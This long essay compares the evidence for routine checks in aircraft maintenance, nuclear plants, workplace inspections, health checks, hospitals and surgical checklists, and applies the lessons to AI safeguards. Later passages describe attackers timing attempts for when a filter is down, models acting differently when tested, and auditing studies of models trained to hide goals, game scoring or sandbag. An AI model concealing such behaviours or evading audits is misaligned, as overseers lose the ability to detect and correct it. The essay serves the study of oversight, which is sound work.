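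The first maintenance programme for the Boeing 747 scheduled eight items for removal and overhaul at a fixed age, and the DC-10's scheduled seven, compared with 339 for the earlier DC-8. Turbine engines no longer had an age limit, which more than halved the number of spare engines airlines needed to cover time in the workshop. Some of the drop in scheduled overhauls probably reflects better design, since backup systems had made many failures harmless. Nowlan and Heap had helped to develop the new approach, so they were not neutral judges of its success.

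### How an overhaul can introduce faults

Overhauling a working machine can introduce faults. A mechanic may fit a part badly, or a replacement part may have a defect that the old one did not. Such faults tend to show up soon after the unit returns to service, a pattern engineers call infant mortality. A unit with a low, steady failure rate therefore enters a new period of higher risk after each overhaul. Nowlan and Heap conclude that, for this reason, scheduled overhauls often raised the overall failure rate of complex items.

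United's experience with lighter repairs supports them. From 1962 it tested "conditional overhauls", in which mechanics corrected the cause of a failure, did whatever else the unit needed to meet its performance standards, and checked known points of wear. Units repaired this way had fewer early failures than units that mechanics had completely rebuilt, and the analysts found no other notable difference. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit of lighter repairs if the units that got them were in better condition to begin with.

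### The decision method

Reliability-centred maintenance grew out of these findings. It requires a reason for every scheduled task, and planners start from the consequences of a failure rather than the age of the part. They first set aside the tens of thousands of items whose failure would only require a repair, which leaves several hundred to study.

For each of these items, planners list what it is supposed to do and how it could fail to do it. This takes thought because one item can have several functions that fail separately. An aircraft's brakes, for example, have to stop it, slow it gradually, help it turn on the ground and prevent skidding. Planners then list the causes of each failure. An engine can lose thrust, for instance, because turbine blades break away.

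The next step is to ask whether the crew would notice the failure during their normal duties. They would notice the loss of turbine blades, for example, because the engine would shake and lose power. If the crew would not notice a failure, it is hidden, and the item needs some scheduled task.

Planners then ask whether a visible failure would endanger people, disrupt flights or only cost money to repair. An aircraft with several engines can keep flying after one fails, but blades that break loose can tear through the engine case and damage the aircraft, so planners count this failure as dangerous. They also treat a failure as dangerous if nobody can show that it is safe.

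Planners only then look for a task that could detect or prevent the failure. They prefer an inspection for early signs, because mechanics then remove only the units about to fail. For example, turbine blades usually work loose before they break away, so a mechanic can turn the turbine slowly, feel the blades with a probe and remove the engine in time. If no inspection would work, planners first consider overhauling the item at a set age, and then consider discarding it at a set age instead. Each task must be applicable, meaning it can work on this kind of failure.

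| Task | Applicable if |
|---|---|
| Inspect for early signs | Mechanics can detect a definite sign of a specific kind of failure, and the time between sign and failure is fairly consistent |
| Overhaul at a set age | The chance of failure rises rapidly at an identifiable age, most units or a large share of them reach that age, and the work restores their resistance to failure |
| Discard at a set age | For dangerous failures, tests show that none should happen before that age. For costly ones, the item passes the first two tests for an overhaul |
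| Test whether the item has already failed | The crew would not notice the failure, and no other task would work |

Finally, planners ask whether the task is worth doing, or "effective" in Nowlan and Heap's terms. The standard depends on the consequences of the failure. A task that addresses a dangerous failure must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, however cheap the task is. A task that addresses an expensive failure must cost less than the failures it prevents. A task that addresses a hidden failure must keep the item working enough of the time.

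If no task passes both tests, engineers must redesign the item if its failure is dangerous, but the airline can let it run until it breaks if the failure is only expensive. These first decisions rest on limited information, so the airline revises them as it collects data in service. Other operators adopted similar rules. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* gives nearly the same conditions for maintenance at a set age.

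The method also gives a reason for choosing a particular inspection interval. Suppose a crack becomes visible 1,000 flying hours before a part breaks, and each inspection has an independent 0.9 chance of finding it. With inspections every 1,000 hours, mechanics have one chance to find the crack and miss 10 percent of cracks. With inspections every 500 hours, they have two chances and miss 1 percent. The right interval depends on how long a crack is visible before the part breaks, and hardly at all on how often cracks form.

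### Why checks for hidden failures survived

An engine's fire detector is meant to run continuously but gives no sign if it stops sensing. The fire extinguisher is idle until there is a fire, so the crew may not learn that it is broken until they need it. Neither failure causes harm on its own, so either can last for years.

Nowlan and Heap show the danger of unnoticed failures with two devices that each have a 1 percent chance of failing during a flight. If both work at take-off, the aircraft will lose both on about one flight in 10,000, but if one has already failed unnoticed, that rises to about one in 100. Scheduled tests reduce the time that an aircraft flies with an unnoticed failure. Some devices, including the engine fire-warning system, matter so much that crews test them before every flight.

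Engineers can calculate how much protection a given interval provides. Let a standby device fail at a constant rate of λ times a year, and let staff test it every T years with a perfect test and repair it at once. By the exposure-time formula, each failure lasts T/2 on average, so the share of time for which the device doesn't work is about

λ × T/2

With a failure rate of 0.02 a year, the device is unavailable about 1 percent of the time if it is tested every year and about 2 percent if it is tested every two years. If an emergency arises once in 20 years on average, the device will fail to respond about once in 2,000 years with yearly tests and once in 1,000 years with tests every two years. Unavailability is the failure rate multiplied by the average time a failure goes undetected, so a test that misses failures increases it. A yearly test that finds only half of the failures leaves the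 device unavailable 3 percent of the time.

This calculation does not depend on the device's age, because the device is as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth. Replacing it on a schedule would not help, but testing it does. This is why airlines could drop most scheduled overhauls and still require scheduled tests.

Nowlan and Heap say that such tests are always effective if the interval is short enough. That holds only if testing does no harm. Suppose each test puts the device out of service for a time τ, measured in years. The total share of time without protection becomes

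λT/2 + τ/T

which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). If a test takes one day, the best interval for the device above is a little over six months, and it leaves the device unavailable about 1.0 percent of the time. Yearly tests leave it unavailable 1.3 percent of the time and monthly tests 3.4 percent, so monthly testing would provide less protection than yearly testing.

### Longer test intervals at nuclear plants

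Nuclear regulators have accepted longer intervals between tests where a test added little to what other checks already found. A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold radioactive material in after an accident. A leak in it doesn't affect normal operation, so it is a hidden failure. US rules used to require plants to pressurise the whole containment and measure leakage about three times in ten years.

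In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed plants to run the full leak test once in ten years instead. Its analysis found that the full test rarely revealed leaks that local tests of seals, hatches and valves had missed, and that the leaks it did reveal were small. Running fewer full tests would therefore add very little risk.

To qualify for the longer interval, a plant first had to pass two full tests in a row. It also had to continue the local tests, and staff had to examine the accessible surfaces of the containment between full tests. A plant that failed a full test had to find the cause, correct it and pass another full test well before ten years were up. These conditions gave the regulator evidence about each plant's own containment and some way to notice if the longer interval was a mistake. Two passes are a small sample, so the decision depended more on the overlap with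 the local tests than on a plant's record.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A filter that screens conversations with an AI model does not wear out, so rebuilding it every six months just because the time had passed would make little sense. Rebuilding it could also break something that worked, as some of the retraining described earlier did.

However, AI safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's missing filters were a hidden failure, like a broken fire detector, and a daily test message would have served the same purpose as the crew's check before take-off.

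The arithmetic transfers less well to AI. The standby formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, while software faults often follow a change, such as a new model or an altered setting. Aircraft designers also rely on backups that fail independently, but Anthropic's filters and logs failed together, so multiplying their small probabilities of failure would have understated the risk. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all.

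The biggest difference from fire is that an attacker can look for a time when the safeguard is broken. If a safeguard has the same failure rate of 0.02 a year and a perfect yearly test, a single attack at a random time has a 1 percent chance of coming while it is down. An attacker who tries every week will get through during almost every failure, so the chance of a breach is close to 2 percent a year. Testing twice a year would barely lower that figure, although it would end each breach sooner. To prevent most breaches, the developer would have to test more often than the attacker tries. Attackers also invent new methods, which a test limited to old ones will miss.

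AI developers also have less data. Nowlan and Heap advise analysts to choose a study period with at least 20 failures, which an airline could collect in months from a fleet of similar engines. An AI developer may replace a model before seeing that many serious failures. Airlines had the same difficulty with dangerous failures, because no operator could let enough of them happen to draw a curve. They relied instead on manufacturers' tests and cautious assumptions. An AI developer can use seeded faults for the same purpose.

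## Inspections and check-ups compared with doing without them

Airlines judged overhauls mainly from their own failure records. Researchers in workplace safety and medicine have tested routine checks more directly, by comparing places or people that received one with similar ones that did not. Surprise inspections appear to have reduced injuries in dangerous workplaces, but general health checks have not reduced deaths, even in trials with more than 200,000 people.

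### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected employers fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which the paper appears to give on a logarithmic scale, correspond to falls of about 2 to 16 percent in injuries and 8 to 40 percent in costs. There was no sign that inspected employers lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

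Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) described two errors this can cause. Inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. If a factory that averages four injuries a year has nine, an inspector may visit, and the number will probably drop back towards four even if the visit had no effect.

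Injury logs can also make inspections look less effective than they are. Inspectors often find an employer's log incomplete and order the employer to keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Levine and his co-authors avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection doesn't give anyone a new reason to file or withhold a claim.

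The study was less like a clinical trial than Levine told Congress. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn employers for inspection, so they could not compare those drawn with those not drawn. Instead, they built a comparison group matched on industry, region and size. A US Department of Labor review therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The comparison group may also include a few employers that Cal/OSHA had drawn but inspectors had decided not to visit. In the study's favour, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

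The benefit seems to have lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. Levine estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over those years. Only about $33,000 of this is workers' compensation. The rest is indirect costs, such as lost production, which Levine assumed to be two to five dollars for each dollar of compensation, a range taken from an insurer's survey of business executives.

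### The federal inspection lottery

A lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave the same three researchers a better experiment. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect, so this time the researchers knew which workplaces had not been chosen.

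*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces on inspection lists from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over the inspection year and the following three. Only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

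*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a larger effect. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the draw, which made the two groups more alike. If the 3 percent reduction came entirely from the extra 56 percent of workplaces inspected in the chosen group, each inspection reduced injuries by a little over 5 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the longer follow-up and from how the researchers allowed for the timing of late inspections. The 3 percent estimate deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

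The federal study also had to use injuries that employers reported themselves, which the California study had avoided. An employer might underreport injuries after an inspection to avoid another. The study reduced this risk by focusing on injuries serious enough to cause time off work, which are harder to leave out. OSHA also audited a random sample of reports.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, similarly found, using a different method, that inspections reduced the rate of cases involving time off work or restricted duties. OSHA put workplaces on its target list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it, which were much like them but less likely to be inspected.

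Inspections may be worth paying for even if their effect is modest. Each inspection under the federal programme cost OSHA about $3,400. That works out at about $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate of injuries prevented, and $1,400 on the higher one. Neither figure includes what employers spent making their workplaces safer.

### What made the inspections consequential

Federal inspectors arrived unannounced. According to the appendix to the published study by Johnson and colleagues, they walked through the workplace looking for hazards and then discussed their findings with management. A few weeks later, OSHA cited the employer for any violations and usually imposed a fine, which it often reduced if the employer had fixed the problem immediately.

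Whether an inspection leads to a penalty seems to be important. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2013 and found strong evidence that inspections leading to a citation or penalty reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. It also judged the mere possibility of an inspection less effective than a penalty. But inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so inspections without penalties may achieve little partly because those workplaces had fewer hazards to remove.

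The Institute found moderate evidence that the first inspection improves compliance most and that later ones add substantially less. The federal researchers left out workplaces that had received a comprehensive inspection in the previous two years, or three years from 2009. Their estimates therefore apply to inspections after a long gap and could be too high for a workplace that OSHA inspects every year.

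Choosing where to inspect could matter more than inspecting more often. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest reduction in injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. These gains are simulated, though models trained on earlier years still worked when tested on later ones.

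### Trials of general health checks

A general health check tests someone who does not feel ill for several diseases or risk factors. Cochrane's *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality*, a 2019 review by Krogsbøll, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche, combined randomised trials that had invited some adults to one or more health checks and left others to their usual care. Fifteen trials reported results for 251,891 people. In the table, a risk ratio of 1 means that the two groups fared equally well, and a ratio below 1 means that the group invited to health checks fared better.

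| Outcome | Trials | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 11 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.03 |
| Death from cancer | 8 | 1.01 | 0.92–1.12 |
| Death from heart or circulatory disease | 9 | 1.05 | 0.94–1.16 |
| Heart disease, fatal or not | 4 | 0.98 | 0.94–1.03 |
| Stroke, fatal or not | 3 | 1.05 | 0.95–1.17 |

The first row is based on 21,535 deaths, enough for the trials to have detected a small benefit. Health checks might still have reduced deaths by up to 3 percent, the lower end of the interval. The trials also measured the effect of being invited to a health check, and some people who are invited don't attend. If 60 percent attended, a 5 percent reduction in deaths among them would be a 3 percent reduction across everyone invited. The data are just compatible with a benefit of that size, but not with a large one.

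The main objection is that many of the trials are old. In *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Disease-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, a comment on the review, Fogleman points out that these trials predate most modern recommendations on cancer screening, cholesterol and depression, and that most took place outside the United States and Canada. He argues that doctors should keep offering preventive services that have evidence behind them. Better treatments could make early detection more valuable today. But if family doctors now offer more of these tests during ordinary appointments, a separate check will find less.

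Newer evidence has not changed the overall conclusion. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 studies, including 22 randomised trials. Ten of the 13 trials that measured deaths found no significant reduction. In one Danish trial, researchers invited some people to up to three checks and followed 17,845 participants for 30 years. Heart disease was equally common among those invited and those not invited, but strokes were 14 percent more frequent among those invited. Because the trial measured many outcomes, the increase in strokes may be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a large undetected benefit.

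Wang and colleagues judged 14 of the 22 trials to have a high risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths as moderate, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had rated it high.

Their review also shows how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. In a study of 625,279 older people in China, those who had regular health checks were 56 percent less likely to die during the study than those who did not. No randomised trial of general health checks in the review found a reduction close to that size. Like the employees who completed their phishing training, people who attend regularly may already be more careful, and people who are very ill may be unable to attend. An organisation that compared only attenders with non-attenders could conclude that an ineffective programme had saved many lives.

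Trials in people at high risk are more encouraging, though they conflict. In one trial of 4,195 older people, 8 percent of those offered preventive visits died within two years, compared with 11 percent of the others. In another, of 2,558 people, 9.8 percent of those offered preventive services died, compared with 8.2 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Cochrane excluded trials limited to elderly people, which partly explains why its conclusion is more negative than that of Wang and colleagues.

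### How a check can find problems without improving health

Health checks find disease. Wang and colleagues cite a British study of 138,788 people in which diagnoses of high blood pressure rose by 3.3 percentage points more among those who attended a check than among those who did not. People offered checks were also more likely to start preventive medicines. These checks did well on the usual measures of a testing programme, such as the number of new findings and the share that someone acts on.

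Health checks can fail to improve outcomes for several reasons. Cochrane suggests that family doctors already identify many high-risk patients when they come in for other reasons, so a check only brings the diagnosis forward. Those most at risk may not attend, or may not follow up on abnormal results. Habits are also hard to change. In seven of the eight trials that looked at smoking or alcohol, health checks did not reduce either.

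A check-up can also correctly identify a condition that never needed treatment. *Regular Health Checks*, a survey of the subject, explains that many healthy people with common risk factors would never have developed the diseases those factors are linked to. For them, a diagnosis brings further tests, medicines and worry without any possible benefit. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. It is hard to detect because when a patient takes medicine and stays well, the treatment seems to have worked.

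An invented example shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Suppose that a check on 1,000 people finds 60 with a raised risk of heart attack. Doctors would soon have found 40 of them anyway, and only 10 of the other 20 begin treatment. If each of those 10 had a 10 percent chance of a heart attack and treatment reduces it by a quarter, the programme prevents

10 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.25 heart attacks

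The programme could report 60 correct findings yet prevent, on average, only a quarter of one heart attack. If the tests and medicines seriously harmed even one person in 1,000, the check would do more harm than good. The same check could prevent several times as many heart attacks among people at higher risk who see doctors less often.

### Hospital deaths during surprise inspections

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, inspects them every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection is unannounced and lasts about a week. If hospitals take more care only while inspectors are watching, deaths should fall during that week and return to normal afterwards.

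*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths among hospital patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, the study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 percent of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others, a difference of about one death in 560 admissions.

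The effect was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. After adjustment the reduction was 0.38 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect there may be very small. The number of admissions did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals improved their figures by turning patients away.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently, and the study's secondary outcomes don't explain it because they did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggests that staff concentrate harder and make better decisions when they are observed. Staff behaved differently during a check, much as some AI models do when they recognise a test, but here a real patient outcome improved.

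A benefit confined to inspection weeks does little for patients in general. If a hospital is inspected for one week every two years, a reduction of 0.18 percentage points in that week lowers its average mortality by less than 0.002 points. Doubling the number of inspections would still leave the average reduction below 0.004 points. Healthcare Dive reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they were as vigilant all year, but this assumes that staff can sustain that vigilance.

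The prospect of an inspection might keep standards up all the time, making even the weeks before and after safer than they would be without inspections. The study does not rule out this benefit of accreditation. To measure it, researchers would need a comparison group of similar hospitals that nobody inspects. The much larger *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) lacked such a group, because it compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed instead.

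The effect in hospitals was short-lived, but injuries in California stayed lower for five years. One possible reason is that a machine guard fitted to satisfy a safety inspector stays in place after the inspector leaves, while extra concentration by hospital staff lasts only as long as they keep making the effort.

### Two results for the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items that an operating team goes through with each patient. It is triggered by an operation rather than a date, but it is relevant here because hospitals have used it both voluntarily and when required to, with very different results.

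Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after hospitals in an international study introduced a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, repeated the comparison after the province's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. They studied 101 hospitals, comparing about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

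| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| International study, deaths in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| International study, complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario, complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The first study, which was international, found that deaths almost halved after the checklist was introduced. Based on that result, the World Health Organization estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and the British health service began a national programme within weeks. In Ontario, the odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times what they had been before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out an effect as large as the international study's there.

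The Ontario result still doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If the checklist caused the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. The drop could also be due to chance or a longer trend, since surgery tends to become safer over time. The same trend may have made the checklist look more effective in the international study, which had no comparison hospitals without the checklist either. Staff in that study also knew that researchers were watching them, just as staff in an inspected hospital know that they are being watched. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to be effective.

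Results from single hospitals can be misleading. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant changes in each direction. If one of the six had published only its own figures, the checklist would have looked like a clear success.

### Whether Ontario's hospitals used it properly

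The checklist's defenders reply that Ontario tested a form, not the practice it was meant to encourage. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted that such figures were accurate, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Hospitals counted their own use for a public table, so they had a reason to record a checklist as complete even if the team had rushed through it.

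Evidence from elsewhere gives some support to this objection. After a Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death for those patients fell to 0.23 times the earlier level, but did not fall where staff completed it partly or not at all. Proper use may not explain all of this difference, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Urbach and colleagues, who cite the Dutch study, think that such differences between patients probably explain much of the result.

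The checklist's benefits may depend on training. Apart from the international study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes in the international study improved even though teams did not complete every item, which led to a debate about whether the list itself or a change in how staff worked together had caused the improvement.

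Canadian supporters of the checklist, including people who had helped to introduce it there, went further in an article published by Longwoods. They criticised the Ontario study's methods and worried that its publication would harm patients. Their experience is relevant, but they also had a stake in the programme's success. Urbach and colleagues returned to the question in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*

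Both sides could be right, because a checklist may prevent deaths when a trained team uses it attentively, but a rule that makes hospitals report completed checklists may not produce such teams. To test this, independent observers could have watched a random sample of operations and recorded whether staff stopped, spoke and listened. Researchers could then have compared deaths between hospitals that used the checklist well and those that only reported using it, adjusting for how ill their patients were. The Ontario result is still more relevant to a health ministry deciding whether to make the checklist compulsory, because it measures what happened under such a rule.

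### What separated the successes from the failures

These procedures differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate a cause. Comparisons within each field are more reliable. Inspections had larger effects where they led to penalties. Health checks looked more promising in some trials of older or high-risk people than in the general population. The checklist had its largest reported effects where hospitals combined it with training or volunteered for a study.

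In each of these comparisons, results were better where a finding was more likely to lead to a change. A workplace with one of the highest injury rates in its industry probably has hazards that its managers have tolerated for years, and a fine gives the managers a reason to remove them. A healthy adult who already sees a doctor has fewer undiscovered problems, and nobody can make them take medicine or stop smoking. In Ontario, the ministry could make hospitals report completed checklists, but that did not oblige surgeons to listen to nurses.

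Whether the change outlasted the check also mattered. The modest effect of workplace inspections is worth more than it first appears, probably because it lasts. A 4 percent reduction in serious injuries over four years can justify a single visit, but maintaining a 2.5 percent reduction in deaths that lasts one week would require inspectors to be there almost constantly.

The number of problems found was a poor guide to whether a procedure worked. Health checks produced many correct diagnoses but did not measurably reduce deaths. Completion rates were no better a guide, since Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the checklist. The researchers could judge these procedures only because they counted injuries and deaths and compared them with the numbers without the procedures.

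## How to tell protection from ritual, and when to retire a procedure

Managers can test whether a scheduled check protects anyone by planting a fault to see whether the check finds it, or by leaving the check out for some teams and comparing them with the rest. These tests are more informative than the counts managers usually start with, which are the incidents the organisation has had and the problems the check has found. At a single company, both counts are usually too small to settle the question. The test results can then go into a simple calculation of whether the check is worth running again.

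### The cases side by side

| Procedure | What it could detect | Who acted on it | Measure of its effect | Result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three-month evaluations | Dangerous abilities | Anthropic | None published | Unknown | Six months from 2024, no separate interval since 2026 |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Failures that staff knew of or looked for | Anthropic | None, though commentators traced some discoveries | No discovery traced to a report | Continue |
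| Red-team reruns | Weakness to the attacks tried | Developers | Attack success before and after repairs | Large falls, smaller for unfamiliar attacks | Continue |
| Cybersecurity tests of AI agents | Ability to break into systems | Developers and AISI | None | Found dangerous behaviour, but harmed outsiders | Anthropic halted outside tests, then resumed them with stricter rules |
| New York's hiring audits | Gaps in selection rates | Employers, if they chose to | Count of published audits | 18 of 391 employers had one, effect on hiring unknown | Continue |
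| Regular password changes | Nothing, since everyone changes | Every user | Guessing new passwords from old ones | 41% guessed with unlimited attempts | NIST advised against them, then prohibited them |
| Annual phishing course | Nothing, since it only teaches | Staff | Clicks by time since the course | No loss of protection over the year | Continues |
| Aircraft overhauls at a set age | Wear | Mechanics | Failure rates by age | Little benefit for most parts | Airlines dropped most of them |
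| Tests of standby equipment | Failures the crew would not notice | Mechanics | Calculation from failure rates | Less time without protection | Continue |
| Workplace inspections | Hazards and violations | Employers, who could be fined | Injuries, compared with similar workplaces | About 3 to 9% fewer | Continue |
| General health checks | Diseases and risk factors | Doctors and patients | Randomised trials | No measurable fall in deaths | Continue |
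| Surprise hospital inspections | Lapses in care | Hospital staff | Deaths in inspection weeks and nearby weeks | 7.03% against 7.21% | Continue |
| Surgical checklist in Ontario | Missed steps | Operating teams | Deaths before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, possibly by chance | Supporters disputed the result |

Nobody measured whether the procedures reduced harm in any of the AI cases. The closest measure is how often attacks on a model succeed, and a lower success rate in tests doesn't guarantee less harm in use.

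Good evidence did not always determine whether a procedure was kept. Airlines dropped most overhauls, but employers kept the phishing course. An airline pays for its own overhauls and also loses money when an engine fails, so it has a financial reason to balance the two. An employer that drops a phishing course may displease a regulator or an insurer, whatever the effect on security. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest asking who would gain if an ineffective procedure ended.

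### Incident counts and clean records

Suppose that a company expects four serious incidents a year and has only two in the first year of a new quarterly test. The number has halved, but this often happens by chance. If incidents are independent and arise at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of two or fewer is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.24

The company would therefore have two or fewer incidents in about 24 percent of years even if the test did nothing. If the test did halve the rate, the company would need about 11 years of records before the change and 11 after it to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. AI developers replace their models long before that. A company with 100 incidents a year could detect the same halving with about six months of records before the change and six months after it.

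The timing of new procedures can also make them look more effective than they are. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), organisations find it easy to add requirements after an incident. The next year will often have fewer incidents even without the new requirements, as in the example of the factory inspected after nine injuries.

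A clean record is just as hard to interpret. If each run has the same chance of finding something and the runs are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on that chance after 12 runs without a finding is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

After a year of clean monthly tests, the chance that the next test finds a fault may still be more than one in five. Reducing that upper bound to 5 percent takes 59 clean tests, which is nearly five years of monthly tests or fifteen years of quarterly ones. Even then, the bound covers only faults the test can detect, so a system full of other faults would produce the same clean record.

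### Planted faults and auditing games

Seeding a system with faults can show whether a procedure with a clean record would catch a problem if there were one. The organiser should choose faults like those that have caused trouble before and put them in a copy of the system that no customer uses, without telling the testers which runs contain one. A developer can recreate each past incident and see whether the current procedure would have caught it.

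Even ten planted faults can help distinguish a stronger test from a weaker one. A test with a detection probability of 0.5 will find at least four of the ten about 83 percent of the time, while one with a probability of 0.2 will do so only about 12 percent of the time. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, though. A test that finds five of them could have a true detection probability anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.81.

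AI researchers call one version of this an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to identify it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams identified it. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, testers without access to the models' internal workings could not identify which models deliberately underperformed. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so the results are hard to repeat.

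Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They started with 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained the models further so that they rarely admitted to the behaviour. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

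| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Giving an agent more tools did not always help. An agent with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as one without them, and often followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring. Similarly, adding another test to a quarterly round could make a developer less likely to find a fault if staff have to divide their attention.

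The results also show that repeating a test can be a poor substitute for changing it. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs when it used conversation alone, but in 15 of 16 when the second AI wrote the openings. If a quarterly test had a one-in-16 chance of finding the fault each time, a developer would need 11 runs, or nearly three years, for an even chance of finding it. The changed test would almost certainly find it the first time. But no tool was best for every model. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2 percent, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

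The rates in real audits may be lower. Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, and their main results come from variants of a single model. The scoring also ignored wrong guesses, but staff in a real audit would have to investigate up to nine false leads for each correct one. However, the agent used a fairly small model, and a more capable one might do better.

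Alignment assessments test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in July 2026 that their reliability is poorly established, and the range of results in AuditBench supports this. A developer that announces that an audit found nothing worrying should also publish what share of planted behaviours the same audit found, since a clean result means much less at a detection rate of 22 percent than at 90 percent.

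Planted faults could also help settle disputes about methods. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that tests that ask a model to describe its values or say what it would do in an imaginary situation may be ill-suited to judging how AI systems act in real use. Testers could check this by training an agent to misuse its tools and then seeing whether its questionnaire answers show any sign of it.

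### From a finding to a decision

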